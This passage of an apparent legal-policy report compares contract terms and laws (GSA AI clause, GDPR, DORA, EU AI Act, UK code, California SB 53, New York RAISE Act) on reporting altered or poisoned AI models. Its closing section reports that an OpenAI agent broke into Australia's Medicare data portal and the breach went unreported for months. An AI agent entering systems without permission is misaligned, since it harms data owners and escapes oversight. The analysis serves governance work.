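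Makdessi had sold a large part of his advertising business for up to $147.5 million, payable in instalments. If he broke his promise not to compete with the business, he would lose the remaining instalments and have to sell his other shares at a reduced price. The court decided his case together with that of Barry Beavis, a motorist who had challenged an £85 charge for overstaying a two-hour parking limit (New Law Journal's *Bad news on parking from Supreme Court*). It upheld the clauses in both cases (UKSC Blog's *New Judgment*).

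Two older cases that the judges discussed are closer to the hospital's problem. In one, the House of Lords enforced a clause requiring a shipbuilder to pay £500 for each week of late delivery. In the other, a garage had to pay the tyre company Dunlop £5 for every tyre it sold below the list price. Dunlop lost nothing directly on such a sale, but it had an interest in protecting its whole distribution system. A hospital could similarly argue that it needs to hear about every mismatch in time, including those that turn out to be harmless, because it can't know beforehand which ones will be.

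A payment that increases with the delay is therefore safer than a single large sum. Courts have long started from the presumption that a sum is a penalty if it is the same for trivial and serious breaches. A charge of $1 million for any breach of the response clause would be the same for a call that came five minutes late as for one that never came. The hospital could justify $2,000 an hour as the cost of having a doctor re-examine eight patients at $150 each, plus $800 for extra nurses and administration.

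The UK Supreme Court also confirmed that judges assess a clause as of the date of the agreement. If $2,000 an hour was reasonable then, the host owes it even if no patient came to harm. If the sum was a penalty, the clause fails completely, and the hospital has to prove its loss in the ordinary way. When two well-advised parties of similar strength have negotiated a contract, judges start by strongly presuming that the parties knew best what was legitimate. A small hospital and a global cloud host may not be of similar strength, but the host, which would have to pay, is the stronger party.

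The US rule focuses more on loss. For sales of goods, states have adopted a uniform text. The Massachusetts version, the General Court's *Section 2-718*, permits agreed damages only in an amount that is reasonable given the anticipated or actual harm, the difficulty of proving the loss, and the inconvenience of getting another adequate remedy. An unreasonably large sum is void as a penalty. A hosted model looks more like a service than a sale of goods, so the general rule in the Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of US contract law, is probably more relevant. The Court of Appeals of Washington (1989) quoted that rule, which also depends on anticipated or actual loss and on how hard the loss is to prove.

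Under either rule, the parties should record how they arrived at the figure. An opinion published by the Maryland Courts describes an employer that demanded $50,000 under a contract clause from a former employee who had joined a competitor. The employer had based the sum partly on its experience of an earlier lawsuit and partly on a friendly competitor's contract. The trial court held that the employer hadn't shown a rational connection between the sum and the expected damage, so it treated the clause as a penalty and awarded $1. A hospital that copies its figure from another hospital's contract runs the same risk.

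Making checks optional could avoid English law's penalty rule, but it would protect integrity poorly. The rule covers only payments for breaking a duty. If the host had no duty to run hourly checks and received a lower fee for months in which it skipped them, a court would probably treat the reduction as part of the price, although judges look at the substance of a term and not its label. The host could then stop checking whenever it was willing to accept the lower fee.

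### Why payment doesn't replace restoration

The contract should state that the host must still give notice, preserve evidence and restore the service after it has paid. Otherwise, the host might decide that paying $2,000 an hour was cheaper than employing an engineer at night, and the payment would not protect the next patient. The contract should also state which loss the sum covers, and limit it to the loss caused by late notice. An agreed sum normally replaces ordinary damages for the same breach, so a payment described as covering "any integrity violation" could prevent the hospital from recovering the much larger cost of a patient's injury.

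The hospital can't count on a court to order the restoration either. According to the UK Supreme Court, judges should ordinarily refuse to order a party to perform a contract if money would be an adequate remedy. The hospital could argue that money is not adequate when patients are at risk, and it might win, but the ruling would probably come after 05:00. It therefore needs measures it can use without a court: the right to suspend the model, its own copy of the relevant logs, and access to an approved release that another host could run.

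## Contract terms and legal duties that already exist

The hospital, the host and the developer wouldn't have to write every term themselves. Laws on personal data, banking and AI already require some suppliers to report incidents, and the US government has put similar duties into its contracts for language models. But many of these rules mainly cover stolen or exposed data, so a host that finds altered weights and no missing data has to check what triggers each duty.

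### The US government's clause on language models

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the US government buy from. In 2026 it wrote a clause, numbered 552.239-7001, for contracts that involve AI. It released a draft on 6 March and later extended the comment period to 3 April, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required suppliers to protect government data from "unauthorized alteration, or corruption" as well as from disclosure. It also set four time limits:

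- within 72 hours of discovering a confirmed or suspected incident, the supplier had to notify the contracting officer (the official in charge of the contract), and then send daily updates until it had resolved the incident;
- within seven days of identifying a change that materially increased bias, weakened safety guardrails or made answers less truthful, it had to describe the change and its purpose;
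- at least 30 days before a planned material change to the AI systems it had disclosed, or before adding a new service provider, it had to give written notice;
- for at least 90 days from a security incident involving government data, it had to keep the logs and forensic copies.

The draft took its definition of an incident from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act. Under the Act, an incident includes anything that, without lawful authority, jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system. A digest mismatch like the one at 02:00 would therefore have been at least a suspected incident, even if nobody had copied any records.

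The draft also covered unannounced updates by the supplier. The supplier had to make a reasonable effort to let the agency use the old and new models side by side for 30 days before a major version replaced the old one, or 15 days for a minor version. The agency could then repeat its acceptance tests before it lost the version it had approved.

The 90-day period is flawed because it starts at the incident rather than at its discovery. If an intruder altered a model in January and the supplier noticed in June, the supplier could already have deleted the logs without breaking this rule.

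### The June revision and its four supplier roles

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June and accepted comments until 3 August, as its notice in the Federal Register, GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), records. The revision covered only language models that process government data. Its biggest change was to divide the suppliers behind a contract into four roles, which Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) defines as follows:

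- the developer designs, trains or makes available the underlying model;
- the system operator hosts the model and runs it;
- the system integrator adapts it to a particular use, for example with system prompts and guardrails;
- the service provider delivers the finished application to government users.

Each role had its own companion clause, and a company with several roles had to follow several. The prime contractor, which signs the contract with the government, had to pass the duties on or get a statement from each supplier that it had met them.

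*GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) compares the two drafts. In the second, the 30 days' notice now covered adding, replacing or materially changing any model or any of the four kinds of supplier. After an emergency or unplanned change, the contractor had to notify the government immediately and then describe how it could undo the change. In each notice, the contractor also had to explain how it had evaluated the change.

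The contractor must give 30 days' notice of a planned upgrade, report an intruder's edit within 72 hours, and give notice of a fault that makes answers worse within seven days. The seven days start only when the contractor identifies the change. Anthropic took about three weeks to begin investigating its routing fault of August 2025, and a contractor that was equally slow could still have given notice on time.

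### What suppliers objected to

Most companies that sell AI services to the government rent the model from another company. *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, 2026), written for an association of government suppliers, argues that these companies can't promise 30 days' notice of a model change because they often learn of a new version only from the developer's release notes. Large developers don't negotiate their standard terms or write compliance statements for individual customers.

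The Business Software Alliance (2026) also said that contractors cannot "flow up" duties to developers. It asked GSA to limit the clause to the developers themselves. Its members include OpenAI and Microsoft, so the burden would fall partly on its own members. PSC (2026), another contractors' association, welcomed several revisions but called the passed-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

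The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement also objected to the reporting rules. The June draft required notice within 72 hours of "any known non-adherence" to the clause, so contractors would have had to report a late form as urgently as an altered model. Contractors already report cyber incidents under the rules for defence contracts and FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, so a single incident could lead to several reports with different deadlines. The Coalition also wanted a separate definition of an AI incident.

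The objection is convincing for advance notice, since a contractor can't announce a change before hearing of it. It is weaker for incidents, because the 72 hours start only when the contractor discovers the incident, and it can report it then. The association's best suggestion was for GSA to negotiate terms with the leading developers itself and give contractors a list of those that accepted. GSA buys for the whole government, so it has far more bargaining power than a small contractor that rents a model through a web page.

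### The clause now in force

GSA issued the final text of the clause on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October. It is a class deviation, meaning that GSA departs from its own purchasing regulations for a whole class of contracts. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, it remains policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation, which would require another round of public comment. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause applies to new GSA solicitations and that contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's largest set of standing contracts, in an update scheduled for 6 November.

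The clause is therefore in force but still provisional, and it is narrower than either draft. It applies only if the government is buying a system in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes directly into that model or comes out of it. A contractor that uses a chatbot in its own back office is exempt.

GSA accepted several of the objections. The general 72-hour duty now covers only material violations of the clause, and starts when the contractor has actual knowledge of one. A report filed under FedRAMP or another federal rule can count as notice if it contains substantially the same information and the contracting officer gets it at the same time. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) also lists a new deadline. When a developer withdraws a model, the contractor has five business days after the developer's notice to tell the government. This solves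 the problem of unknown changes, but only for withdrawals. Other material changes, such as adding or replacing a model, still require 30 days' advance notice.

Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the duty to report incidents now covers those that affect a model used in the contract and may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. Altering the model's weights seems to qualify, because it can make the model's outputs wrong, and government data includes those outputs. Altering logs is less clearly covered, because the final clause excludes metadata and logs from the definition of outputs. A contractor could argue that an intruder who edited only the logs had not affected government data. An agency that relies on those logs to investigate incidents should ask for a separate promise about them.

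The final clause also changed which suppliers have duties. GSA removed the definitions of the four roles, although Mondaq notes that the text still mentions them. The contractor now must pass the duties to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate the system, but only if they handle government data. Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, had argued in the summer that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

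That principle works well for confidentiality, because a company that never receives the data can't leak it, but it works badly for integrity. A developer can train a model, sign it and hand it to a cloud host without seeing any government records. If an intruder had poisoned the model before release, the developer might be the only company able to find out, yet the clause would not require the contractor to extend the reporting duty to the developer. Integrity duties should cover everyone who can change the model. Even without that requirement, the contractor has good reason to ask the developer to promise to report, because the contractor remains responsible to the government.

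The government may suspend the use of a model at any time. If it ends an order because of the contractor's failures, the contractor is liable for the cost of shutting the system down only up to 25% of that order's value. The clause doesn't replace an agreement on who restores the last approved version and by when.

### European rules on personal data and banking

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. In the example, the hospital is the controller and the host is a processor. Under Article 33, the processor must notify the controller of a personal data breach "without undue delay". The controller must then notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Article 28 requires a written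 contract in which the processor promises to help with these duties and to allow audits.

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a failure of security that leads, accidentally or unlawfully, to the destruction, loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. If such a failure let somebody change a patient's recorded allergies, the host of the hospital's records would have to tell the hospital, even if no outsider had read the record.

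Altered weights are a harder case, because weights aren't normally personal data. The hospital could argue that the altered model put false urgency ratings into patients' records, and the host could reply that it had changed no existing record. Both arguments are reasonable, and nobody should have to settle the dispute at 02:10. If the contract names the digest mismatch as the trigger event, the response can begin without settling it.

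The GDPR also doesn't say how many hours "without undue delay" allows. European regulators treat the controller as aware once the processor has informed it, so a slow processor delays the start of the 72 hours. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the controller's deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification only for high-risk breaches. This would make a fixed deadline in the processor's contract more useful.

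Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU have had stricter rules since January 2025 under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Article 30 lists what their contracts with technology suppliers must contain. One required term obliges the supplier to help when an incident affects its service, either at no extra cost or at a price fixed beforehand, such as an hourly rate. The supplier therefore cannot charge more because the customer needs help urgently.

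But DORA doesn't limit the rate or specify how quickly the help must arrive. A supplier could meet the requirement by charging €5,000 an hour and sending an engineer days later, so the bank still has to negotiate both the rate and the response time. For services that support critical or important functions, the contract must also give the bank audit rights, an exit plan and notice of any development that might materially affect the service. A bank that rents a fraud detection model could use the notice requirement to demand notice of new versions.

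DORA's definition of an incident includes harm to the integrity and authenticity of data. A bank has to report a major incident to its supervisor within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. With such short deadlines, the bank needs its suppliers to notify it of incidents in less than three days.

### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

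The AI Act has the most to say about altered models, but the relevant parts mostly don't apply yet. They concern "high-risk" systems, and the Act's list of these includes systems for triaging emergency patients. Three articles bear on the hospital's problem:

- Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components.
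- Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act.
- Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of them, within 10 days if somebody has died, and within two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted.

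These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers have since postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement covers Articles 15 and 25. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it will have little effect until the other rules apply.

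Even then, Article 73 will require a report of an altered model only if the alteration leads to a serious incident, meaning death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights. If the nurses stop using the altered model at 02:15 and no patient comes to harm, the developer doesn't have to report anything. The article also has a rule that any contract could copy. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not change the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. Had there been a serious incident, the engineer who restarted the server and erased the altered weights would have broken this rule.

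Article 25(4) comes closest to requiring an advance agreement, but it covers only the developer of the triage system and the suppliers of its parts, not the hospital as customer. It exempts most free and open-source components, but not general-purpose models.

Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For the most capable models, a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to comply. Its signatories promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, such as the theft of its weights, within five days. An attack that altered the weights would probably count too, if it was serious enough. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The reports go to the EU's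 AI Office, and customers have no right to receive them.

### The UK's code on AI cyber security

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, is also voluntary, but it is closer to what a customer needs. Under the code, developers should publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they share, so that others can verify those components. Developers and operators should have a tested incident plan and be able to restore a known good state. They should also help users contain an incident, under a process agreed in the contract.

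Under the code, operators should tell users before a model changes, and developers should help operators evaluate the change, for example by providing preview access and numbered versions. The code sets no penalties and no deadlines in hours. A customer can make it binding by requiring compliance in the contract, but would have to add such deadlines.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Accessing or modifying a model's weights without authorisation, or stealing them, counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

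The condition excludes most cases that a customer would want to know about. If an intruder plants a backdoor in the weights of a model with millions of users, and the developer discovers it before anyone has used the trigger, this part of the law doesn't require a report. It also doesn't require one if the altered model has given thousands of people bad financial advice. This part of the definition covers only the weights, so an edited system prompt, such as Grok's in May 2025, falls outside it even if somebody is hurt, unless another part of the definition applies.

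SB 53 is stricter about prevention. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework describing how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, including by their own staff. This duty applies even if nobody has been injured. If the protection fails, however, the developer usually doesn't have to disclose it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required a report of stolen or improperly accessed weights if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm, even without an injury. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on condition of amendments, which largely replaced its definitions with California's. An unauthorised modification of weights is therefore reportable in New York, as in California, only if it results in death or bodily injury. New York's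 reporting deadline is 72 hours, much shorter than California's. On 17 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a new unit to lead enforcement of the Act, according to Crowell & Moring.

The RAISE Act's original wording shows that lawmakers had another option besides requiring reports of everything and waiting for an injury. The injury condition does keep the number of reports down, and a state office that received one for every mismatched digest would soon stop reading them. It also avoids early reports about weaknesses, which could help attackers if they leaked.

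### What starts each duty

| Instrument | What starts the duty | Who must act | How fast | Does alteration count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSA clause: incidents | An incident affecting the model that may affect government data | Contractor tells the contracting officer | 72 hours from discovery | Yes |
| GSA clause: planned changes | A material change, such as a new model | Contractor tells the contracting officer | 30 days before | Only planned changes |
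| GSA clause: harmful changes | A material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers worse | Contractor tells the government | 7 days | Yes, if it has one of these effects |
| GDPR, Articles 28 and 33 | A breach of security affecting personal data | Processor tells controller; controller tells regulator | Without undue delay; then 72 hours | Yes, for personal data |
| DORA, Article 30 | An incident related to the supplier's service | Supplier helps the financial firm | As the contract provides | Yes |
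| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm linked to a high-risk system | Provider tells the authorities | 2, 10 or 15 days | Only if it leads to serious harm |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | A serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | Signatory tells the AI Office | 5 days | Probably, if serious |
| UK code (voluntary) | An incident or a planned model update | Developers and operators help and inform users | No fixed time | Yes |
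| SB 53 | Access to, modification or theft of weights that causes death or injury | Developer tells the state | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | Only if somebody dies or is injured |
| RAISE Act (from 2027) | Largely the same as SB 53 | Developer tells the state | 72 hours | Only if somebody dies or is injured |

All of these instruments cover more than disclosure, which is better than their emphasis on data suggests. The gaps come from the conditions they attach to alteration and from who receives the report. The state laws, Article 73 and the EU code require reports to an authority, which may be able to spot a pattern across many incidents but won't immediately warn an affected customer such as a hospital. Only the GSA clause, the GDPR, DORA and the UK code deal with what a supplier owes its customer.

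### What providers' standard terms promise

A customer outside government and banking depends mostly on the provider's standard terms. These terms help most with model versions. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models under dated names, which stay with one version, and general names, which move to newer versions. Anthropic's published policy is to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Google has promised two weeks' notice by email before it changes the model behind one of its "latest" names.

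The GSA clause requires contractors to give the government 30 days' notice of a material change, so a contractor that gets two weeks' notice from Google is already in breach when the email arrives. If the contractor uses a dated model name and gets 60 days' notice of retirement, it has a month to choose a replacement and still meet the deadline. Dated names resolve part of the industry's objection about unknown changes, at least for contractors who can choose how they access the model.

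A dated model name identifies the model but not the servers and software that run it, and these caused Anthropic's faults in August and September 2025. The customer also has to trust that the provider still serves the same weights under that name, unless the customer can check using attestation or a statistical test.

Providers promise much less about integrity incidents in their standard terms. Their data-protection agreements commit them to report breaches of customers' personal data, as the GDPR requires. OpenAI's and Anthropic's ordinary business terms don't appear to include a promise to tell customers that somebody altered a model's weights, its system prompt or the software that runs it. Both companies have described incidents publicly, but they did so voluntarily, and customers can't enforce a voluntary practice.

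The remedies are even weaker. Availability guarantees, where providers offer them, typically give the customer a credit if the service is down, but a model that gives altered answers all night counts as available. The same business terms generally limit each side's liability to the previous 12 months' fees. If the hospital pays $5,000 a month, it could recover at most $60,000, which may not cover the legal costs of one injured patient's claim.

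A large customer can negotiate terms that override the contractor's conflicting commercial terms, as the GSA clause does. But that clause binds only the contractor. If the contractor rents the model on standard terms, it must report an incident to the government within 72 hours of discovering it, even though the developer never promised to tell the contractor about such incidents. A smaller customer can at least use dated model names, keep its own logs, and ask for one added sentence that requires notice of any unauthorised change to the model or its instructions.

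### The Medicare breach as a test

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government learned of it only in September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay was at least 63 days (30 June to 1 September), or 21 times the 72 hours that several of these rules allow.

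None of the instruments in the table would clearly have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government:

- The GSA clause protects the US government's data in models that it has bought.
- The GDPR's duty to notify a controller falls on that controller's own processor, and OpenAI was the intruder.
- DORA covers suppliers to financial firms.
- SB 53 includes loss of control over a model, but again only if it causes death or bodily injury. Its rule on models that deceive their developer requires evidence of a materially increased risk of catastrophe.
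- The EU code might cover the breach if it counts as a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, but the report would go to Brussels.

Australian law has a similar gap. The Privacy Act requires an organisation to notify people of a serious breach of data it holds. The body that held the Medicare data therefore had this duty but may not have known about the breach, while the company whose agent caused the breach had no such duty.

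A contract between customer and supplier can't close this gap, because the owner of a system that an agent breaks into usually has no dealings with the agent's developer. A law has to require developers to notify the owner directly when their agent enters or changes a system without permission. As in the hospital's contract, the deadline should run from the moment the developer's records show the intrusion, even if nobody has read the alerts yet.
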